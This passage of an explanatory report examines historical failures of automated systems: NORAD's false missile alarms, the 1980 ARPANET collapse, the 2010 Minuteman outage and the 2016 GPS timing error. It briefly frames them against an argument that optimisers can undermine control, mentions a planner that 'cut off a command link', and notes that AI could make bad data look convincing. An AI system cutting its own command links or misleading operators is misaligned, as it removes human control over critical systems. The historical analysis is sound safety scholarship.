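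Two minutes later SAC sent its crews to start their engines again, and the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the data, and the conference ended four minutes after the first false display. The false numbers continued for another ten minutes. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

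On 6 June, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, noted in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the day's false alarm had not reached the level of a threat assessment conference. But GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists one for that date, apparently in error.

### How unusual the alarms were

Conferences were part of the daily work of missile warning. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, or 3,703 in 18 months. That is nearly seven a day. Duty officers held another 78 and 69 to assess possible threats to North America, or 147 in all, which works out at about two a week. Only four alarms in that period led to a threat assessment conference:

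- On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body that was falling out of orbit and reported a missile launch.
- On 9 November 1979 simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computers.
- On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in an exercise, and the possible landing area of one included part of North America. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that this conference ended after five minutes.
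- On 3 June 1980 the faulty chip produced its false counts.

Every routine conference followed a real physical signal or a change to the sensors. Many natural events look like a missile launch in infrared, and the satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a real launch. Faults inside the computers and communications equipment were far rarer, but they caused two of the four threat assessments. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that two or three such faults occurred each year, although nobody had kept records before June 1980.

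Checking two independent sensors against each other probably works best against errors that begin at the sensors. If sunlight or a fire causes a false satellite detection, the radars will find no missile. The chip changed the message after NORAD had finished its analysis, so this check could not have kept the false numbers out. It helped officers recognise the error only because some of the sensor data also reached them directly.

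Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been only seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. Four threat assessments in eight months may therefore indicate that the system had become less reliable after NORAD networked its computers in the 1970s. The comparison is weak, however, because Brzezinski's summary does not define a false alarm and one of the four assessments began with a real launch.

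### The November 1979 alert and the call to Brzezinski

The alarm of 9 November 1979 had a different cause. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running on NORAD's computers as a test, and its output somehow reached the live warning displays. A later National Security Archive headline puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. Unlike in June 1980, the false data appeared at NORAD as well as at SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

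Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested to Carter five days later. In a message quoted by the State Department's Office of the Historian, he expressed concern at reports that nobody had told Carter or the defense secretary about the alert.

The date of one famous false alarm from these years is uncertain. Robert Gates, later the CIA director and secretary of defense, recalled Brzezinski's account of a 3 a.m. telephone call. Odom told Brzezinski that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

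The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's remark that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer. Kimball (2019), writing in *Arms Control Today*, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the call better, since that alarm began before 2:30 a.m., and Odom was listening to the conference that night. The figure of 2,200 also looks like an error the chip produced, although 250 does not, and neither number appears in Brown's list of what the displays showed.

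Another early-morning alarm may have added to the confusion. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had brought him into a conference at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. That alarm involved a single missile, so it cannot account for all of Gates's story, but Brzezinski may have confused two or more nights. Until a record made at the time settles the date, the call in Gates's story is poor evidence for how far either alarm went.

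### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. The evidence supports this conclusion as far as the use of weapons is concerned. No missile attack conference took place, and the bombers never left the ground. Even if they had taken off, senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before sending them to attack.

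As head of the GAO, however, Bowsher (1985) told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgements can be reconciled, because starting engines can be premature without being a step towards launching an attack.

The senators also argued that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly assessed the false data. This argument is harder to accept. According to Brown, the duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning, since the boards that showed NORAD's numbers also showed that the sensors had detected nothing. The officers still sent crews to their aircraft and spent 18 minutes in conferences about numbers that contained no information about missiles.

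SAC's rules explain part of this. In the 1950s and 1960s some nuclear-armed bombers were always in the air, where an attack on their bases could not destroy them. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, and Brown explained that their alert status therefore had to rise on any missile warning, however unlikely. The duty controller followed this rule. Given how quickly a submarine-launched missile could arrive, starting the engines was a modest precaution on 3 June. It is harder to justify on 6 June, when everyone knew that the system had produced the same kind of error three days earlier. SAC's further 13 minutes on alert are even harder to justify.

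The error was also unusually easy to recognise. Hart and Goldwater list three clues: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. A fault that sent the same steady, believable count to every post would have removed the last two clues. Software that turned bad data into a coherent assessment, as an AI system could, might have removed them too. In either case, the officers would have had to trust the sensors over a convincing display. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thought the officers might also have reacted more strongly during a crisis or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm.

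Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers on duty on 3 June could have dealt with a genuine attack that began with stray data. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data were false. A checklist is useful when there is no time to think, but nobody can write one for every situation. The senators left open whether training gave officers the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgement. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real warning.

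### The repairs and what they cost

NORAD and SAC made four main changes, which Hart and Goldwater describe:

1. New software traced each message through its preparation, to check that what went out matched what had come in.
2. A new display at NORAD showed what the other command posts were receiving.
3. The continuous test message changed to a format that reported only the state of the lines and contained no missile counts. If NORAD's equipment sent a message that did contain them, an alarm would sound in its command post.
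4. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

The third change dealt most directly with the design fault, because a wrong digit could no longer turn a line test into an attack report. The fourth was the only one that would help against a false warning with some other cause, but it left the bombers slightly less time to escape. According to Budura, SAC would wait until NORAD expressed high or medium confidence in its data, or until direct sensor data arrived. The government has not released the full procedures. It withheld the passage describing them when, in January 2025, it declassified *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum on the repairs.

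The senators also complained about how the military bought its computers. Federal law required it to buy missile-warning computers through the same process as computers for payroll and leave records, and an upgrade typically took five to seven years. The senators did not say that this process had caused the false alarms, but Jack Brooks, who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, thought they were implying it and asked the GAO to investigate.

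The GAO found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused either the alarms or the five-year delay to NORAD's new computer system. It blamed the alarms on procedural errors and too few software checks of outgoing warnings. The new system was late because eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices had divided the work, with only one of the offices at NORAD, and because the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use a standard military computer that was not designed to process data as they arrived.

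The most expensive repair was a separate centre for testing software, which had little to do with the chip. NORAD built it after the November 1979 alert, at a cost of $16 million, so that simulated attacks would never again run on the live system. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before that alert but was refused for lack of funds. Bowsher put the price of the chip at 46 cents and the total cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facility at over $16 million.

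Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that false warnings were still occurring despite these repairs. NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those at the other three command posts, so the same sensor readings could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had recognised that problem in 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences by 1985.

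## Networks blocked by their own control messages: ARPANET in 1980 and the Minuteman missiles in 2010

A few months after NORAD's false alarms, the loss of two binary digits stopped the entire ARPANET, a Defense Department network and the forerunner of the internet. ARPANET began in 1969 as a research project, but by 1980 the Defense Communications Agency ran it, and the agency's *ARPANET Information Brochure* (1980) called it "an operational DoD network". It linked computers in the continental United States, Hawaii, Norway and England, and only people on official government business could use it. The agency's *ARPANET Newsletter* (1980) reported more than 66 switching computers, or nodes, and an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 users.

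ARPANET mainly served research and had no built-in protection for classified messages, so no nuclear orders were lost when it collapsed. The collapse is still evidence of how an automated military network can fail.

### How the nodes shared information

ARPANET broke each message into small packets and sent each packet along the path that was quickest at that moment. Finding that path required delay measurements from the whole network, so each node measured the average delay on its own lines and reported it to all the others between one and twelve times a minute. Every node calculated its own routes from these reports. The calculation was an optimiser in the sense used here, with low delay as its objective.

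The reports spread by flooding, meaning that each node sent every new report to all its neighbours, which sent it to theirs, and so on. A report usually reached every node in about a tenth of a second, according to *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981). Eric Rosen worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman, whose staff monitored and repaired the network.

Flooding needs a stopping rule, or copies of a report would circulate forever. ARPANET gave reports sequence numbers, and each node remembered the number of the last report it had accepted from every other node. It accepted and passed on reports with later numbers and discarded those with earlier ones.

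The numbers had six binary digits, so they ran from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0. A larger number was therefore not always a later one, just as one o'clock can come after eleven. Report *n* counted as later than report *m* if either of these conditions held:

- *n* > *m* and *n* − *m* ≤ 32
- *n* < *m* and *m* − *n* > 32

Under the first condition, 10 is later than 7. Under the second, 2 is later than 62, because the difference is 60 and the count must have passed zero in between. The rule works as long as all the circulating reports from any one node have numbers close together. The designers had good reason to expect this, because even at a dozen reports a minute a node needed more than five minutes to use all 64 numbers, and each report stopped circulating within a fraction of a second.

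### One report with three numbers

On 27 October 1980 node 50 malfunctioned and dropped off the network. Its neighbour, node 29, stayed on but had a hardware fault that made it lose binary digits, so that a 1 in its memory could turn into a 0. When engineers examined the memory of other nodes, they found it full of reports from node 50, which was no longer sending any. The reports were identical except for their sequence numbers, of which there were three:

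| Sequence number | In binary | Difference from the number above |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 101100 | |
| 40 | 101000 | The digit worth 4 is missing |
| 8 | 001000 | The digit worth 32 is missing |

Rosen inferred that node 50 had sent a single report, number 44, and that a faulty node had resent it, first with one bit missing and then with two. The original could instead have been number 8, with bits added, but hardware of this kind lost bits much more often than it gained them.

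The "later than" rule gives a strange result for these three numbers:

- 44 is later than 40, because 44 − 40 = 4, which is at most 32.
- 40 is later than 8, because 40 − 8 = 32, which is exactly at the limit.
- 8 is later than 44, because 44 − 8 = 36, which is more than 32.

Each number counts as later than one of the others, so none is the latest. A node that held report 8 accepted report 40 when it arrived and sent it to all its neighbours. It then did the same with 44, and then with 8 again. The queues in the nodes' memory held reports 8, 40, 44, 8, 40, 44, and so on.

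The nodes processed routing reports before most other work, and the stream of reports took up most of their processor time and memory. Neighbouring nodes exchanged short "hello" messages to test the line between them. When the nodes had no memory free to receive these messages, their software declared working lines dead. Users across the country lost their connections and saw the error message "net trouble".

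Rosen's team planned to prevent a repeat by changing "at most 32" in the first condition to "less than 32". The difference between 40 and 8 is exactly 32, so it then fails both the first condition and the second, which requires more than 32, and neither number is later than the other. A node that holds report 8 now keeps it when either of the other two arrives, which breaks the cycle.

This small change prevents all cycles caused by two lost digits. Such a cycle can occur only if the two digits are worth more than 32 together, while each loss on its own stays within the limit. Under the old rule, that happened whenever a number lost the digit worth 32 and any other digit, one after the other. Under the new rule, each lost digit can be worth at most 16, so two can be worth at most 24 together (16 plus 8). Other cycles remain possible. For example, 20 still counts as newer than 0, 40 as newer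 than 20, and 0 as newer than 40. Rosen warned that nobody could guarantee the network against related problems.

Later designers stopped using circular sequence numbers. Radia Perlman's 1983 paper on broadcasting routing information pointed out the problems in ARPANET's scheme and helped make this type of routing work, according to *10 papers* (2007), a reading list in a networking journal. In OSPF, a later routing standard of the same type, sequence numbers are 32 bits long and run in a straight line, so the report with the larger number is always more recent, according to *LS sequence number* in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia. A router that reaches the last number must clear its old report from the network before starting again at the first.

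### Why no check caught the error

ARPANET protected packets against lost digits with a checksum, a number calculated from the packet's contents. The receiving node recalculated it to see whether anything had changed on the way. But a node that needed to resend a report built a new packet from tables in its memory instead of keeping the original. If the tables had lost a digit, the new packet carried the wrong sequence number and a checksum that matched it, so the receiving node could not detect the error. There was a similar gap at NORAD, where the chip changed the numbers after the analysis and before transmission.

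The nodes could have checked their tables every time they used them, but this would have taken a lot of processor time or memory, and both were scarce. The Defense Communications Agency had told users that summer that the nodes were 1960s minicomputers without enough memory for improvements. Rosen's team had thought continuous checks would use too many resources for a problem that might occur once a year. This was a reasonable estimate of frequency, since the failure was the first of its kind in a year and a half. Rosen's explanation leaves out the damage a single occurrence could do, which turned out to be serious.

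The hardware also had a parity check, which stores an extra digit with each piece of data to reveal when a single digit has changed. The operators had switched it off because most of its alarms were false, and every alarm halted the node until somebody travelled to the site to restart it. A newer model of node, due to enter service that autumn, could correct single-digit errors. If it found an error it could not correct, it would stop carrying traffic, but staff could still control it remotely.

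OSPF includes a version of the check ARPANET lacked that takes less computation. Routers periodically verify the checksums of their stored reports, and a router that finds an incorrect checksum should at least restart, according to *OSPF Version 2* (Moy, 1998).

### Repair through the failed network

The staff at the control centre learned of the failure from many telephone calls. They dialled some nodes directly and found them running, but with their lines marked as down. Restarting the nodes in their own building helped only until the staff reconnected them, because neighbouring nodes promptly sent the bad reports back. Within an hour the staff had a remedy, which was to change the software on every node so that it ignored reports from node 50. This did no harm, since node 50 was off the network anyway.

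Distributing such a change normally took minutes, but on 27 October it took hours because most nodes had no staff on site and the control centre could change their software only through ARPANET. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on October 27th* puts the whole outage at four hours. Restarting every node simultaneously would have cleared the bad reports immediately, but the staff had no way to do this. They could confirm by telephone that the nodes were running, but could not control them that way.

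Out-of-band control is a way to reach and repair a system without depending on that system. Engineers have known its value for decades, but Rogers, a large Canadian telephone company, still lacked it in 2022. On 8 July that year, Rogers staff deleted a filter while upgrading their network. Routing information flooded the central routers, which had no limit on how much they would accept, and they crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and emergency calls failed. The network Rogers used to manage its equipment ran through those same routers, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review published by the Canadian regulator.

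Rogers had to send people to the sites. Its staff also relied on Rogers telephones, so the company sent them competitors' SIM cards to let them talk to one another. Staff needed about 14 hours to find the cause, and the outage lasted 26 hours. An automated risk assessment had made the mistake more likely. The software had first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. After the first five phases went well, it rated the sixth as low risk, so nobody had to test the change in a laboratory. But the earlier successes were little evidence that the sixth phase was safe, because it removed a different safeguard.

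Rogers has since built a separate management network, with backup connections from other companies. In letters listed in the CRTC's *General Information* on the case, Rogers told the regulator in 2025 that it had carried out all of Xona's recommendations, and in July 2026 that the measures were still working. A separate management network costs money, and it gives attackers another way in unless the operator secures it as carefully as the main network.

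### How far optimisation was to blame

Rosen found that the routing software had worked correctly on 27 October and produced routes that were "correct and consistent". The fault was that a high-priority process had consumed the resources that everything else on the machines needed. Its role in choosing routes was incidental. Rosen wanted the nodes to detect any such runaway process and put themselves into a state from which the control centre could restart them. In Amazon's 2025 cloud outage, automated maintenance software also stopped a service it was meant to keep running.

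The collapse meets the first two premises of the argument from ordinary optimisation but not the third. ARPANET searched for the paths with the lowest delay, and its score left out the processor time that routing reports used. But the endless circulation of reports did not improve that score, and no node's route search selected it. It came from a broken part, combined with a comparison rule and a flooding procedure that both worked as specified. A network with fixed routes could have failed in the same way if it had spread other status reports by the same method.

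The same network did have an optimisation problem, though a less dramatic one. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes how it arose in heavy traffic. Suppose that two regions exchange 100 units of traffic over two links, A and B, each of which can carry 60 (the figures are illustrative). The links can easily carry the traffic if it is split evenly. But if most of it is on A, the reported delay on A is long, so every node switches to B at the same moment. The next reports show B overloaded and A nearly empty, so the traffic moves back, and half the capacity is idle at any time.

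Every node had chosen the best path for its own packets without regard to the effect on other nodes' traffic, a choice Khanna and Zinky called "greedy". The reported delays exaggerated the effect, since a busy line could appear 20 times less attractive than an idle line of the same speed. The swings also produced more routing reports, which took more processor time, but the network stayed up.

In July 1987 engineers changed how lines were scored but kept the method for finding routes. Among lines of the same speed, a busy line's score could now be at most three times an idle line's, and it could change only a little from one report to the next. Traffic therefore moved off a busy line gradually. Average round-trip delay at peak hours fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds, even though traffic had grown by 13 per cent. Khanna and Zinky credited the new score with most of the improvement, but part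 of it came from traffic having shorter distances to travel by then.

This case comes much closer to the four premises. The nodes searched for the lowest delay, the score omitted the effect on other traffic, and before 1987 nothing limited the resulting shifts. It still differs from the case of the planner that cut off a command link, because that planner did achieve a higher score. ARPANET's nodes often did not get the short delays they had calculated, since the calculation was out of date as soon as they all acted on it. Service was poor for years, but engineers could measure and correct the problem while the network kept running.

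### Fifty missiles out of contact

Thirty years after the ARPANET collapse, a misplaced circuit card filled another military network with its own status messages. F.E. Warren Air Force Base, near Cheyenne, Wyoming, had three squadrons, each with 50 Minuteman III nuclear missiles. Each squadron had five underground launch control centres, connected to the missile silos by buried cables. A centre normally looked after ten missiles but could take over all 50 in its squadron.

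The centres regularly sent electronic queries to the missiles to check their condition, taking turns so that the messages would not collide. Early on Saturday 23 October 2010, one centre sent its queries in the wrong time slot and the messages jammed. Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, an Air Force spokesman, told Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, that the centre "didn't wait to take its turn". Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the effect to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

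All five centres lost contact with the squadron's missiles. The crews received "launch facility down" warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010), although nothing was wrong at the silos. ARPANET's nodes had declared good lines dead for much the same reason. The messages that would have shown that the lines were working could not get through.

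The silos' intrusion alarms were also offline, according to reporting in The Atlantic quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010). The Atlantic blamed a power failure, which the Air Force denied. Security forces spent several hours inspecting all 50 sites to make sure nobody had broken in.

The crews restored contact much faster than ARPANET's engineers had. They switched control of all 50 missiles to a single centre, and communications returned once they had isolated the faulty centre and shut it down. General Frank Klotz, who led the missile force's parent command, said this took about 46 minutes (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Closer to the Root Cause*). Crews were on duty in the launch control centres, whereas most of ARPANET's nodes were unattended.

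The first explanation was a faulty part, though Thomas said in the Taipei Times (2010) that the cause could also be the way it was installed. In a report of 15 November 2010, investigators found that a replacement circuit card sat an eighth of an inch short of its proper position in the slot. Burns (2013), in *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force*, quotes their remark that the scenario "sounded very familiar", because the same problem had occurred in 1998.

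Officials had already acknowledged that the same type of part failed at two other missile bases in the late 1990s, according to Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine identified the bases as Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota. The investigators of the 1998 case had recommended laying a straightedge across the cards after replacing one, to check that all were fully inserted. The Air Force never carried out some of their recommendations. The 2010 investigators thought the straightedge check might have prevented the outage.

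The Air Force insisted that it had never lost the ability to launch the missiles (Associated Press, 2010). If the president had ordered a launch, a crew in an airborne control centre could have sent the command. Thomas told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected", but the Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying "never significantly affected".

John Noonan, who had served on missile crews at the same base, called the outage "a big deal, no matter what the Administration says". He told a panel, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that in 300 shifts of 24 hours he had seen a crew lose contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times. He considered losing 50 at once more serious because nobody could monitor the security of the sites for 45 minutes. The Senate was about to vote on New START, a nuclear arms reduction treaty with Russia,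 and Noonan used the outage to argue that reliability would matter more if the treaty passed.

The Federation of American Scientists article *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* replied that the outage hardly mattered for deterrence. For the outage to matter, Russia would have had to be considering an attack at that moment, know about the failure, and be willing to face 1,500 American warheads but not 1,550. This is a good answer to the claim that the outage exposed the country to attack, but it does not address Noonan's point about security, since an intruder at a silo would not need to know the balance of warheads.

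The claim about launching is plausible, because the airborne system existed for this purpose, but the outage did not test it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had activated the backup that Saturday, because the country was not on high alert.

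## The wrong time broadcast by GPS satellites in January 2016

On 25 and 26 January 2016, half of the US Air Force's GPS satellites broadcast a wrong correction for converting GPS time to civil time. Clocks in telephone networks, radio transmitters and laboratories around the world jumped by about 13 microseconds (millionths of a second). The satellites kept transmitting normally, whereas in the ARPANET and Minuteman failures messages stopped getting through.

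### Why civilian networks take their time from a military system

GPS satellites carry atomic clocks, and a receiver works out its position from the arrival times of their signals. Anyone with an antenna can also get the time from these signals for free, normally accurate to a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In May 2016 a federal official told a US government advisory panel that 14 of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors relied on GPS for timing, according to the National Space-Based PNT Advisory Board's *Seventeenth Meeting* (2016).

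Such small intervals matter in digital radio, where neighbouring transmitters send the same stream of bits on the same frequency. *GPS Time Disruptions on 26-Jan-2016* (Mujunen, Aatrokoski and colleagues, 2016) explains that if the transmitters are out of step by as much as 13 microseconds, their signals interfere and radios cannot decode them. Telephone networks need clocks that run at the same rate, and newer networks increasingly need clocks that show the same time. Power companies use instruments called synchrophasors, which compare the alternating current at distant points at the same instant.

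Most of these users want Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of legal time in most industrial countries. GPS time differs from it because GPS time has run without a break since 6 January 1980, whereas UTC occasionally gains a leap second to stay in line with the Earth's rotation. The difference was 17 seconds in January 2016 and later grew to 18. There is also a tiny remainder, which the U.S. Naval Observatory measures for the GPS control station. The satellites broadcast the figures a receiver needs to convert one time to the other:

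correction = leap seconds + A0 + A1 × t

A0 is the remainder at a stated reference date, A1 is the rate at which it drifts, and t is the time in seconds since the reference date, which is negative if that date is still in the future.

### How retiring a satellite corrupted the correction

Satellite 23, launched in 1990, was the oldest in the fleet. Operators decommissioned it at 22:00 UTC on 25 January to make room for a new one. The Air Force blamed the wrong time on a fault in its ground software that appeared when the satellite left the constellation.

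Charles Curry, whose company supports timing equipment in telephone networks, gave a fuller explanation in *SVN 23* (Curry, 2016). He wrote that the software took the reference week for the correction from the oldest satellite on its list. When operators retired earlier satellites, they had first deleted each one from the database. This time, Curry reported, they set the satellite's values to zero while it was still listed, so the software used the beginning of GPS time in 1980 as its reference date.

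Curry's account is second-hand, but the published numbers fit it. The true remainder in January 2016 was almost zero. To express it as of 1980, the software would have had to subtract 36 years of drift, which at 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds per second is about 13.7 microseconds. (The broadcast drift of 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ would give 14.1, but the satellites send a rounded figure, and the rounding can account for the gap.)

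A receiver that also counted from 1980 would have added nearly all of this back. But the satellites send the reference week as a number that runs from 0 to 255 and then restarts. Receivers took week 0 to be the nearest week with that number, which began on 11 May 2014, so they added back only 625 days of drift.

The most detailed analysis is by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, in *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*. Their figures allow a comparison between the faulty data and the last correct data before it:

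| | Last correct data | Faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder at the reference date (A0) | 0 | −13.70 microseconds |
| Drift (A1) | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Reference date | 27 January 2016 | 11 May 2014 |
| Remainder at midnight on 26 January | −0.002 microseconds | −13.02 microseconds |

The time elapsed in the faulty data was 625 days, or 54 million seconds. The drift over that time is 54,000,000 × 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, or 0.67 microseconds, and adding it to −13.70 microseconds gives about −13.0 microseconds. The government's performance standard for GPS limits the error in this correction to 40 nanoseconds 95 per cent of the time. The actual error was more than 300 times as large. A receiver that had applied the leap seconds and ignored the rest of the correction would have been wrong by only about 2 nanoseconds.

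Operators normally send new data to each satellite about once a day, so the routine uploads spread the error gradually. The first satellite began broadcasting it at 23:26 UTC, and the fifteenth and last at 07:46 the next morning. No alarm sounded at the control station, which, like NORAD in 1980, lacked an adequate check on the data it sent out. The operators learned of the problem from users and confirmed it at 07:49.

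The first repaired satellite returned to normal at 11:43 and the last at 13:11, almost 14 hours after the error began. Curry attributes part of the delay to a second software bug that prevented changes to the uploads until the end of the GPS day, but that cannot be quite right, since the GPS day ends at about midnight UTC. Once the operators had a confirmed fix, they updated satellites at about eight times the usual rate.

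The case shows how far a routine automated process can spread one bad value. It is not evidence for the argument from ordinary optimisation, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software was searching for a high score.

### The effects of 13 microseconds

The error reached many thousands of clocks, according to Yao, Lombardi and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps official time in the United States (*The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks*, 2017). NIST could examine about 80 timing receivers, and only about 10 of them were unaffected (Lombardi, *2016 Report on GPS Time Transfer Activities at NIST*, 2016).

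Telephone networks mostly kept working. Chronos Technology's *GPS Anomaly Event*, a case study by Curry's company, reports that one customer's large British telephone network generated nearly 2,000 alarms and messages, and that about two-thirds of its GPS timing units reacted to the error. Many units went into holdover, meaning they stopped using GPS and ran on their own internal clocks. A good internal clock can keep accurate time for a long time, but a cheap one soon drifts enough to disrupt calls. Around 40 units in one global network had no other outside source of time, but their rubidium atomic clocks kept the risk low. None of the customers in the study lost traffic. The company also mentions "more catastrophic" effects on networks it did not support, but it gives no details, and it had a commercial interest in the comparison because it sold support contracts.

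The BBC confirmed that the error had disrupted its digital radio broadcasts, and one listener near Sheffield complained of almost no indoor reception for two days. Curry's diagram of a digital radio network shows two GPS receivers at each transmitter. The second receiver protects against a fault in the first, but both can take the same wrong correction from the satellites, so this was a common-cause failure.

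Magnus Danielson, who designed systems for a Swedish network company, told the advisory board that all the vendor equipment in Berlin had failed and that one trading market could not time-stamp its transactions. *An update on recent GPS timing issues* (Dagle, 2016) reports that the only consequences on power grids were alarms about lost synchronisation. The 13-microsecond error was too small to distort the measurements much, because in a 60-hertz grid it is about 0.3 degrees of the current's 360-degree cycle.

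At Finland's Metsähovi Radio Observatory, an automatic check compared an atomic clock with a GPS receiver every hour. Its designers had assumed that GPS was always right, so the alarm reported a fault in the atomic clock. Staff found that this clock and a second atomic clock were keeping the correct time, and that three of the observatory's four GPS receivers were jumping back and forth at different times. The check had missed the first jump because it covered only one receiver. The observatory later extended it to all four.

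Navigation was unaffected because receivers calculate positions in GPS time and use the correction only to display or pass on UTC. The BBC's *UK radio disturbance caused by satellite network bug* stated that some positions would have been wrong by nearly 4 kilometres, the distance light travels in 13 microseconds, but that calculation would apply only if the satellites' own clocks had been wrong. The Air Force had no reports of trouble with GPS-guided munitions. Karl Kovach told the National Space-Based PNT Advisory Board that most military receivers "sailed right through" (*Meeting Minutes*, 2016).

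### Why some receivers were unharmed

Each set of correction data is valid for six days, and its reference date falls about 70 hours after the start of that period. The faulty data had therefore expired on 14 May 2014. A receiver that compared the validity period with the current date would have rejected the data and looked for another set. Kovach and colleagues checked a grid of points covering the Earth and found that at least one satellite with correct data was always in view.

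Other receivers avoided the error by luck. Curry notes that receivers of the same design behaved differently, perhaps because some did not need new data that night or happened to get it from a good satellite. The 10 unharmed receivers in NIST's sample may therefore include some that made no check. Luck also explains the jumping at Metsähovi, where a receiver's clock was wrong after the receiver took data from a faulty satellite and right again after it took data from a good one.

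Kovach and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing between the data sets a receiver can pick up. It should use a set that meets three conditions:

1. A healthy satellite at least 5 degrees above the horizon is broadcasting it now.
2. Its reference date is between now and 72 hours from now.
3. Its reference date is the latest among the sets that meet the first two conditions.

When they applied the rule to the data from that week, the error stayed within 2 nanoseconds. The second condition kept the error this small, because the faulty satellites were broadcasting a healthy status, as the clock maker Meinberg's *Global GPS Time Anomaly on Tue, Jan 26th* (2016) recorded.

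The rule would miss a wrong value with a believable date, a limitation that Kovach and colleagues acknowledge. If the ground software had sent the same −13.7 microseconds with a reference date of 28 January, the data would have passed the second condition, and the third would have made receivers use it instead of older, correct data. A limit on the size of the correction would catch this error, because the specification requires GPS time to stay within one microsecond of UTC, apart from whole seconds. An error of half a microsecond would still pass both the rule and the limit, and a receiver could detect it only by comparing satellites with one another or with a clock that did not depend on GPS.

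### Who should have caught the error

The Air Force broke its own interface specification, which requires a reference date about 70 hours in the future when a satellite first broadcasts the data. Kovach and colleagues argue that it did not violate its performance standard for receivers that used the data only within its validity period. Even for other receivers, the 95 per cent accuracy target allows 36 hours of excessive error in a 30-day month, and this error lasted at most 13.5 hours. For those receivers, however, the Air Force did break a separate promise that errors above 120 nanoseconds without a timely warning would be extremely rare.

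This reading favours the operator, and two of the paper's four authors worked for the Aerospace Corporation, which supports the GPS programme. Under the specification, each data set "nominally remains valid" for its period. Kovach and colleagues sensibly infer that receivers should treat it as invalid at any other time, but they concede that the specification gives no explicit guidance on choosing between data sets. If most of the receivers NIST examined lacked the check, their manufacturers probably did not think it was required.

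At the advisory board, Ron Hatch asked why anyone permitted timing receivers that did not check the UTC data. Danielson preferred not to assign blame and suggested remedies for users, such as using multiple receivers and other countries' satellites. He added that few telecoms and broadcasting companies monitored their own GPS receivers. A typical installation cost at least $5,000, and he expected buyers to resist paying much more.

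There is a stronger case for starting with checks before upload, because one test there would have protected every user, including those with old receivers that nobody will update. Checks in receivers are still worth having because they also work against faults the operator has not foreseen. Kovach and colleagues recommended both, along with better monitoring of the broadcasts. The Air Force changed its operators' procedures immediately. The Space and Missile Systems Center, which managed the GPS programme, later reported that a software update had fixed the original fault, and it was considering another to protect further against bad UTC data.

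Neither kind of check helps if GPS is unavailable. A February 2020 executive order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to offer operators of critical infrastructure a source of UTC that does not depend on navigation satellites. NIST has since described ways to supply it.

### The ground system in 2025 and 2026

In 2016 the Air Force was already developing OCX, a new ground system to replace the one that had sent the wrong data. The Air Force had originally expected OCX to be ready that year, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system citing insurmountable challenges* (2026). At the May 2016 meeting, Major General David Thompson said that OCX would not fail because it was a "no fail" mission.

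The Space Force, which had taken over GPS, accepted OCX from its contractor, Raytheon, in July 2025. It planned to transfer the satellites to the new system in the 2026 fiscal year, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. But when engineers tested OCX with the real satellites, ground equipment and receivers, they found problems that would have put existing military and civilian services at risk. The Pentagon cancelled OCX on 17 April 2026, after spending about $6.27 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026). Testing before the handover thus prevented a possible failure much larger than the one in 2016.

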